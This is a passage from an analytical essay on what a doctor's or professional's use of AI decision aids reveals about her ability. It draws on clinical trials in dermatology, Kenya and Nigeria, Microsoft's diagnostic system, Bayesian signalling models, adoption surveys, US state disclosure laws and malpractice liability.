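But accepting every answer can also lead to mistakes. In 48 cases the doctor started with the right answer and CORA's was wrong. When she thought that none of the cited sources supported CORA's answer, she kept her own in 23 of 25 cases. When she thought that at least one did, she kept her own in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small and the comparison was not randomized, so doctors who were already unsure may have been more likely both to see support and to switch. Still, doctors seem to find a wrong answer harder to reject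 when it comes with a plausible reference.

In the eye-clinic experiments, patients wanted the doctor to form her own opinion before looking at the AI's. Every doctor in this study did so, but in 17 of those 48 cases they still switched from a right answer to a wrong one, either CORA's or another.

Some screening programmes avoid the problem by not showing doctors the advice. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study by Dembrower and colleagues in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, so it could not lead them to dismiss a case they would otherwise have picked out. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had picked it out.

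### Patients in Kenya and Nigeria

Real visits are harder than test questions because the clinician has to find out what is wrong with the patient before any software can help. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in 16 Kenyan clinics where most visits are with clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma. In the trial, 52 officers had an AI tool and 51 did not. As an officer typed her notes, the language model GPT-4o checked them and showed a green, yellow or red signal with suggestions, which she was free to ignore. Patients did not know whether their officer had the tool.

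Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. Failures included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care elsewhere and having a missed diagnosis. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the tool prevented about five failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 prevented to one caused. They designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a small benefit.

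In the judgment of expert reviewers who read the notes from 2,000 visits, the officers with the tool had 74% higher odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 71% higher odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. An earlier study in the same network of clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), also relied on reviewers, who found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI.

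Better notes may not mean better care. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this at two clinics in Nigeria. Community health workers with three years' training examined 660 patients, wrote a plan for each, and then revised it after reading a language model's comments. A physician then saw each patient independently, provided the actual treatment, and afterwards rated both of the health worker's plans without knowing which one had been revised.

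The health workers said the tool helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, and they changed their prescriptions in 54%. But the physicians found errors in 64% of the plans written without AI and in about 63% of those revised with it. The revised plans left out slightly fewer necessary medicines but included slightly more tests that were useless.

Academic doctors then reviewed the notes of 59 of these patients, whom the researchers chose because the physicians had seen serious problems or large changes. The academic doctors thought the AI had cut the share of plans with errors by 16 percentage points. For the same patients, the physicians who had met them saw a drop of 4 points, which could be chance. Much of the disagreement was about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academic doctors may have known more about the long-term risks, or the physicians may have known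 better which patients would keep up more aggressive treatment. Either way, the favourable reviews in Kenya call for some caution, because those reviewers had also only read the notes.

Neither group of clinicians was good at judging which advice to follow. In Nigeria, the AI's suggestions on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a health worker's plan away from the physician's as towards it. The health workers followed a third of them and did little better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. The Kenyan officers got mostly good advice. Experts examined 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of them. But the officers followed it completely in only 20% of cases and ignored it in 23%, and the experts considered the officers' choices justified in just 28%.

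Clinicians in Kenya also accepted some bad advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined 1,469 records from the same clinics in 2024, before the trial. The AI had made harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the final notes. In 118 visits, the AI's advice led clinicians to remove a risk from their own notes. By these counts the tool removed more risks than it added, but the figures don't show how serious each one was.

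An average can also hide a few visits where the aid matters a great deal. A clinician named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that, without the AI, she would have sent home a child whose possible heart defect a specialist later confirmed. The Nigerian results may show the same pattern, since the share of plans that physicians considered severely harmful fell by about one percentage point, but that difference is only marginally significant.

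### When the AI works alone

The largest gaps between AI and doctors come from studies in which no doctor uses the AI. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in *Science* of the system MAI-DxO. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the system simulates a panel of experts who decide what to ask the patient, which tests to order and when to order more, and revise their working diagnosis.

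The hardest cases were 304 published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on the system, describes how researchers turned them into step-by-step encounters. In each one, a separate language model has access to the full record and reveals a finding only when the doctor or the AI requests it.

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Doctors with textbooks and online references | Doctors without references |
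|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard published cases | 83% | 36% | 22% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% | not given |

These figures come from EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Letting the doctors use references improves on Microsoft's 2025 comparison, in which doctors had no access to textbooks, colleagues or AI, according to Mikhail's *Microsoft claims its AI tool can diagnose complex medical cases* (2025). But the doctors are still generalists working alone, and the hard cases would normally go to specialists.

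The study shows that a doctor facing a case like these could get very good advice, but not how she would use it. If doctors with references responded to MAI-DxO's advice as the dermatology doctors did to CORA's, they would switch to a right answer 64% of the time and resist a wrong one 65% of the time. They would then get about 68% of the hard cases right, assuming their errors were unrelated to the AI's. That is nearly double their score without the AI but 15 points below the AI's own. The real figure would probably be lower, because cases the AI gets wrong are likely to be hard for doctors too, and doctors might not recognise the correct diagnosis of a disease they had never seen.

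The comparison also gives patients no information about the personal ability of doctors who choose such tools. If anything, it suggests that refusing good advice on hard cases is a worse sign of ability than taking it. Microsoft's next study, with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, will compare the AI's assessments of real patients with physicians' independent assessments. This will test the AI more realistically, but it still won't test doctors who use it.

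### Whether weaker professionals gain more

The signalling models depend on the aid helping less able experts more. One reason to expect this is that less able experts make more mistakes for the aid to correct. But the aid helps only if it is right where the expert is wrong, and if she can tell that it is.

The clearest support comes from *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, in which doctors judged stroke cases with and without help from a language model. Junior specialists chose the right treatment 66.7% of the time alone and 83.3% with help, while doctors from other specialties went from 60.0% to 84.6%, closing the gap between the two groups. Expert specialists also seemed to improve, but the difference could be due to chance, perhaps because they had little left to gain. These results are close to what Erlei and Meub assumed in their laboratory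 market, where the aid lifted everyone to the same accuracy.

Radiologists don't fit the pattern so well. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (2024), Yu, Moehring and colleagues studied 140 radiologists across 15 chest X-ray tasks. The weaker radiologists did not consistently gain more from AI, and neither years of experience nor specialty reliably predicted who would benefit. The AI's accuracy mattered more, because its errors made the radiologists less accurate.

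The Norwegian colonoscopy results support the idea that newcomers gain more from AI, but they provide little evidence on whether less able doctors do, because even without AI the inexperienced doctors found polyps in more patients than experienced doctors did.

The assumption fits the Nigerian health workers least well. They were far less trained than the physicians and made errors in most of their plans, so an aid had plenty to correct. Yet the AI did not bring their plans any closer to the physicians' plans. They ordered a malaria test for 54% of patients without AI and 50% with it. The physicians ordered one for 24% and missed hardly any more cases. Part of the problem was that the AI had only the information that the health worker had noticed and typed in. When Abaluck and colleagues gave it the symptoms that the physician had recorded, its advice improved, but only enough to close a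 small fraction of the gap.

### How large a gap in ability the aid can cover

The dermatology study gives a rough idea of how much a patient should care about the personal ability of a doctor who uses an aid. Doctors whose first answer was right had a right final answer 96% of the time. Those whose first answer was wrong had a right final answer 51% of the time. If p is a doctor's personal ability, her expected accuracy with the tool is therefore

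aided performance = 0.96p + 0.51(1 − p)

With the tool, a doctor who is right 80% of the time alone would reach 87%, and one who is right 60% of the time alone would reach 78%. The tool cuts the gap between them from 20 points to 9, so personal ability still matters among doctors who use it, but less than half as much.

A doctor with a personal ability of 65% who uses the tool is about as accurate as an 80% doctor who doesn't. The average doctor in the study gained 12 points from the tool, so a patient who avoided her for a doctor without it would be better off only if that doctor's personal ability was more than 12 points higher. In Erlei and Meub's market, the gap in personal ability between experts who rented the aid and those who didn't was 7 points. Nobody knows how large the gap is among real dermatologists.

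The formula assumes that weaker doctors use the advice as well as the average doctor in the study did. The stroke results suggest that they can do as well or even better when the case is already written down and the question is which treatment to choose. The assumption is least safe when the professional must first examine and question the patient, as the Nigerian health workers had to, because software can't account for a symptom that nobody recorded. A patient who can see either a physician or a health worker with a language model should still choose the physician.

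In mammogram screening, the AI sees the same image as the radiologist but misses different cancers, so a woman has good reason to prefer a service that uses it, whatever she thinks of its radiologists. The choice matters much less for ordinary visits to clinics like those in Kenya, at least over two weeks, because about 98% of patients avoided treatment failure with or without the tool. All of these trials are medical, so clients can't assume the results hold for lawyers or financial advisers who use decision aids, especially when the adviser first has to draw the important facts out of the client.

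## What use reveals when it is common, hidden or disclosed by law

A doctor's use of a decision aid can reveal something about her ability only if she could have done without it, other people know she uses it, and able and less able doctors make different choices about using it. Wide adoption weakens the first and third conditions, and secrecy prevents other people from knowing who uses the aid. Disclosure laws are meant to make that known, but most of those in force do so only in part.

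### How many doctors use decision aids

In early 2026, 72% of the American doctors who responded to the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* used AI for at least one task in their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The association's headline figure of 81% includes the 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offered. Most of this use has little to do with choosing a diagnosis or treatment.

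| Task | Doctors using AI for it, 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, charts and visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Chart summaries | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

Only the last row is clearly a decision aid, but a doctor who asks software what the standards of care say about a case gets something close to a recommendation. If the first row also counts, between 39% and 56% of doctors used a decision aid, depending on how many did both. Use may have grown quickly since then. Among doctors who thought AI help with diagnosis was relevant to their work, 45% already used it or expected to by the end of 2026. The survey was voluntary, so doctors interested in AI may have been more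 likely to answer, which would make all these figures too high.

Lawyers seem to be further along, at 89% in Clio's survey, though that figure also counts any use at all.

It is harder to say how many doctors had a choice about using AI. Only 23% of doctors in the association's survey owned any part of their practice, so an employer has a say in which software most of them use. A doctor who consults a chatbot on her own phone has chosen it, but she can do so without anyone else knowing. Patient privacy also gives doctors a reason to avoid private chatbots that is unrelated to skill or reputation. Concern about privacy was 71% for tools their institution did not provide, compared with 42% for tools it did.

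### What wide use does to the inference

Suppose, as in Erlei and Meub's market, that one expert in three is able. If 90% of able experts and 95% of less able ones use the aid, Bayes' rule gives

P(able | use) = (1/3 × 0.90) / (1/3 × 0.90 + 2/3 × 0.95) = 0.32

The client's starting estimate was 33%, so learning that the expert uses the aid barely changes it. An expert who does not use the aid has a 50% chance of being able. The table compares this case with some others.

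| Case | Able experts who use the aid | Less able experts who use it | All experts who use it | User is able | Non-user is able |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erlei and Meub's first experiment | 45% | 73% | 64% | 24% | 50% |
| Wide use | 90% | 95% | 93% | 32% | 50% |
| Wide use, able experts hold back more | 80% | 95% | 90% | 30% | 67% |
| Wide use, able experts keener | 95% | 90% | 92% | 35% | 20% |

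From the first row to the second, the stigma of using the aid almost disappears, but the credit for doing without it stays the same. Even when almost everyone uses the aid, a gap of five percentage points in use between able and less able experts can make the able ones twice as likely to be among the few who don't.

That credit is fragile, because when able experts are slightly more likely to use the aid than less able ones, as in the last row, a non-user's chance of being able falls to 20%. In a real profession, the remaining non-users might be highly skilled, or they might be close to retirement or work somewhere that can't afford the software. Without data on who they are, a client can't tell which row applies.

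There is also a limit on how strongly use of the aid can suggest low ability. If able experts are a share s of the profession and a share U of all experts use the aid, less able experts can make up at most (1 − s)/U of the users, even if all of them use it. With s at one third and U at 93%, that is 71%, so a user is at least 29% likely to be able, whatever the experts' reasons for using the aid. The minimum falls to 7% if U is 72%, and there is no minimum if U is 17%, the share of doctors who used AI for diagnosis in early 2026. Use of diagnostic AI could therefore still have been strong evidence of either high or low ability at that time. Use of AI for any purpose is closer to the point where it is no longer evidence either way.

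In the second row, if able experts are right 75% of the time and the others 50%, as in the laboratory, users would be right 58.0% of the time without the aid, compared with 58.3% for the average expert. A fair competence penalty for users would therefore be about a third of a percentage point. Non-users would be right 62.5% of the time. A client who chose a non-user over a user would gain 4.5 points in the expert's unaided accuracy, but would give up the 90% accuracy that anyone can reach by following the aid.

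If the penalty is an inference about skill, it should shrink as use becomes nearly universal. Researchers could test this by rerunning the advertisement experiment every year or two, with the same wording and scale, and comparing the results with the rate of use. If the penalty stayed the same while almost every doctor adopted AI tools, it would be hard to defend as an inference about skill.

### Use that patients don't know about

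*Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults in June 2026. When asked whether a healthcare provider had ever used AI in their care, 16% said yes, 37% said no and 46% were not sure. Given how many doctors use AI for something, a good part of the 37% are probably wrong, although a doctor who uses it for some patients may not have used it for these respondents. Only 22% of those who said yes, or under 4% of all adults, thought they understood very or extremely well how their provider had used it.

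These figures measure what patients know, not what doctors conceal. A doctor may have mentioned the software to a patient who forgot, or she may not have mentioned it because she considers it ordinary equipment. Clio's survey suggests that professionals and clients both contribute to the lack of awareness, since far more law firms said they told clients about AI than clients remembered hearing about it.

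Whatever the reason, hidden use greatly weakens what a client can infer from an expert's silence. At the rates in Erlei and Meub's first experiment, if only one user in five told the client, an expert who said nothing would have a 35% chance of being able, compared with 50% if every user spoke up. Silence would be almost uninformative, because most silent experts would be users. An able expert who doesn't use the aid would get hardly any credit for it unless she said so, and a user could falsely claim the same.

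When disclosure is voluntary, it can even be a sign of higher ability. Suppose that 40% of able users tell their clients but only 20% of less able users do, perhaps because able users worry less about looking weak. An expert who says she uses the aid then has a 38% chance of being able, up from the starting 33%, even though less able experts use it much more. Nobody has measured whether able professionals are more likely to disclose. But because they might be, the advertisements in the vignette experiments, in which a doctor volunteers that she uses AI, would be weak evidence of low ability even if we knew that weaker doctors used AI more.

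### What American law makes doctors tell patients

In the Pew survey, 72% of respondents thought it extremely or very important that a provider tell them about using AI in their care, and 81% wanted to be told if AI helped make a diagnosis. Even for scheduling appointments, 56% wanted to be told. Scheduling software doesn't reflect a doctor's skill, so many people must want the information for some reason other than judging the doctor.

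Congress has not passed significant legislation on AI in healthcare, so the rules come from the states, and they differ a good deal.

AGORA's *California Assembly Bill 3030* (2024) covers hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health. Each message must say that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt. The rule also does not apply if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message, so a doctor who asks a chatbot for a diagnosis and then explains it to the patient herself has nothing to disclose. California's Medical Practice Act also requires no specific notice to patients that a doctor is using AI, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026).

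The exemption makes sense if what matters is that a human takes responsibility for the message, but it doesn't help a patient who wants to know how much of the diagnosis came from the doctor.

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 2025, goes further and requires practitioners who use AI for diagnostic purposes to disclose this to their patients. This includes using AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment based on the patient's record, which is almost exactly what this literature means by a decision aid. Practitioners must also review the records that AI creates, but doing so does not excuse them from disclosure. Fines run up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for a deliberate one, and licensing bodies can discipline a practitioner after three violations.

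Another Texas law, HB 149, took effect in January 2026 and is harder to interpret. According to the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a provider who uses AI "in relation to health care service or treatment" must give the patient a disclosure by the day treatment starts, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. But that disclosure is a notice that the person is interacting with an AI system. The Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* interprets the law as covering treatment in which the patient interacts with AI, which would exclude software that only the doctor sees. Patients can't sue under this law, and only the attorney general can enforce it, after giving the provider 60 days to fix the violation.

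The other states' laws mostly concern recordings or mental health care.

| Law | What clinicians must do | Does it cover a doctor who consults a decision aid? |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030 | Label AI-generated messages about a patient's health | No, if a licensed provider reviews the message |
| Texas SB 1188 | Tell patients about AI used for diagnosis | Yes |
| Texas HB 149 | Tell patients they are interacting with AI | Unclear |
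| Louisiana Act 649 | Say so aloud before recording a visit for AI to transcribe | No |
| Rhode Island (2026) | Notify patients when AI records or documents a visit | No |
| Maine HB 2082 | Get consent before AI records a therapy session | No, it bars therapists from using AI for treatment decisions |
| Arizona, from January 2027 | Get consent before behavioural health services that involve AI | Apparently, but only in behavioural health |

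The Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 475* (2026) created the Louisiana rule, which took effect in August 2026. According to the Legislature's *Résumé Digest* (2026), a clinician who breaks the rule is immune from civil liability unless the violation was grossly negligent or wilful. Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan (2026) describe the Maine and Arizona rules in *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare*, and Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026) covers Rhode Island. In most of these states, a patient could read every notice she received and still not know whether software had suggested her diagnosis.

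Even under the Texas law, patients may learn little about a particular doctor. The law doesn't specify when or how doctors must disclose their AI use, so a practice might try to comply by giving every patient the same paragraph saying that its clinicians may use AI. If every practice did this, patients couldn't use the notice to tell able doctors from less able ones. Manatt Health reports that when Colorado revised its broader AI law in May 2026, it accepted general notices, letting companies generally meet the requirement by posting on a public website, and exempted most healthcare providers.

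A law requiring doctors to tell patients about every use would have the opposite effect. In the example above, if every user disclosed it instead of one in five, a client's estimate for an expert who didn't use the aid would rise from 35% to 50%. Able doctors would then gain more by avoiding the software, and Almog's workers did rely on AI less when an evaluator could see it. Patients may have a right to know that outweighs this, but legislators should expect some doctors to use the aid less, even where it would help.

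The American Medical Association asked doctors to rank seven kinds of regulation by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their likelihood of adopting it. Disclosure to patients came last, with an average rank of 4.8, and clear rules on liability came first, at 3.0. This doesn't show that doctors oppose telling patients, since they could think a rule is right even if it wouldn't make them keener to adopt AI.

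### What disclosure costs

The best-known experiments on disclosure, by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, come from outside medicine. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

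Schilke and Reimann (2025) found in *The transparency dilemma* that disclosing AI use reduced trust whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. Changing the wording of the disclosure did not prevent the loss of trust, and neither did telling people about the AI beforehand.

They explain the loss by legitimacy, which is roughly whether people see the way someone works as proper. That is closer to objecting to how a professional does the job than to guessing at their talent. Trust is also a broader measure than competence, so these percentages can't be compared directly with the competence penalty for doctors. Still, the loss of trust appeared even though people judging professors and designers can see their grading and drawings, while people judging doctors can't see their diagnostic accuracy.

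Reimann said that trust fell even among people who knew AI well and used it often. Summarizing all their experiments, Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell less, but still fell, among people who liked technology or thought AI accurate. Reif and colleagues, however, found that the penalty disappeared among evaluators who used AI frequently. Those evaluators were choosing someone for a job, and people who use AI daily may see its use as an asset in a worker without fully trusting workers who use it. If so, wide use of AI would reduce the penalty in hiring sooner than it would reduce distrust.

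The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI* reports that people who stay silent and are later exposed lose more trust than those who disclose. Whether disclosure preserves more trust than silence therefore depends on the chance of exposure. If a professional would lose D in trust by disclosing and E by being found out, she loses less on average by staying silent whenever the probability of being found out is below D/E. For example, if she would lose 1.5 times as much trust through exposure as through disclosure, silence is better for her as long as that probability is below two thirds. Only 16% of Americans are aware of any AI in their care, so most doctors probably face a much lower chance of exposure than that.

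So a professional who cares only about her own reputation will usually say nothing, and the freelancers who kept quiet about AI seem to have reasoned similarly. Fines change this only if regulators find out, and the doctor may be the only person who knows she consulted a chatbot. Patients could lose out because they don't learn about the software, and any who do will discover it rather than hear it from the doctor, which damages trust most.

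### Blame for going without the aid

Fear of a lawsuit may push an able doctor to use a decision aid that concern for her reputation can lead her to avoid. California's medical board defines the standard of care as the level of skill, knowledge and care that other reasonably careful doctors ordinarily show in similar circumstances, so what other doctors do matters. In early 2026, about five in six doctors diagnosed without AI. If nine in ten come to use it, a patient will have a better argument that a doctor was careless if she worked without the software and missed something it would have caught. The standard concerns care and skill, though, and a doctor who gets the diagnosis right without the aid has not harmed the patient.

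Legislators have left liability for AI largely unsettled. According to Manatt Health, states introduced about 20 bills on the subject in the first half of 2026 and passed none. A Missouri bill would have extended malpractice to doctors who rely on AI negligently or excessively. A California bill, AB 2575, would have stopped AI developers and the hospitals that deploy their tools from using a clinician's failure to overrule the software as a defense. The bill also dealt with protection for clinicians who do overrule the software, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). The governor vetoed the bill on September 30.

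On the same day, California enacted AB 1979, which takes effect in January 2027, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*. An April draft would have required healthcare providers to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on a decision aid and that a professional exercised independent judgment. The final version in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) only requires them to take reasonable steps to ensure that the professional "retains the ability" to exercise that judgment. A doctor who accepts the software's answer every time can therefore comply. Because the law lets a doctor choose whether to overrule the aid, her overrides could in principle still reveal something about her. However, it gives her no special protection if she overrules good advice.

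The worked example of Dai and Singh's model shows how liability would affect the signal. There, able and less able experts behave differently when a reputation for ability is worth between 2 and 22. Now suppose that every error an expert makes without the test also costs her K in lawsuits and insurance, in the same units. Skipping the test costs the able expert, who is wrong 10% of the time, an extra 0.1K on average, and the less able one, who is wrong 30% of the time, an extra 0.3K, so the range becomes

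2 + 0.1K to 22 + 0.3K

The range is 7 to 37 when K is 50 and 12 to 52 when K is 100, so an able expert whose reputation is worth 10 still skips the test at the lower K but orders it at the higher one. The threat of lawsuits discourages all experts from skipping the test, but it discourages less able experts more, because they make more of the errors that patients sue over. If a reputation is worth 30, less able experts copy able ones by skipping the test when there is no liability, but they stop when K is 50. Experts therefore refuse the aid less often, and refusal becomes a better sign of ability.

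This assumes that an expert who follows the aid is safe from blame. In vignette studies, people tend to blame a doctor less for a mistake she made on a decision aid's advice, and if juries did the same, doctors of every ability level would have a reason to consult it. A law like the Missouri proposal would weaken that reason by making it risky to follow bad advice as well. The risk would be greater for doctors who can't recognise bad advice, who may often be the less able doctors who need the aid most.
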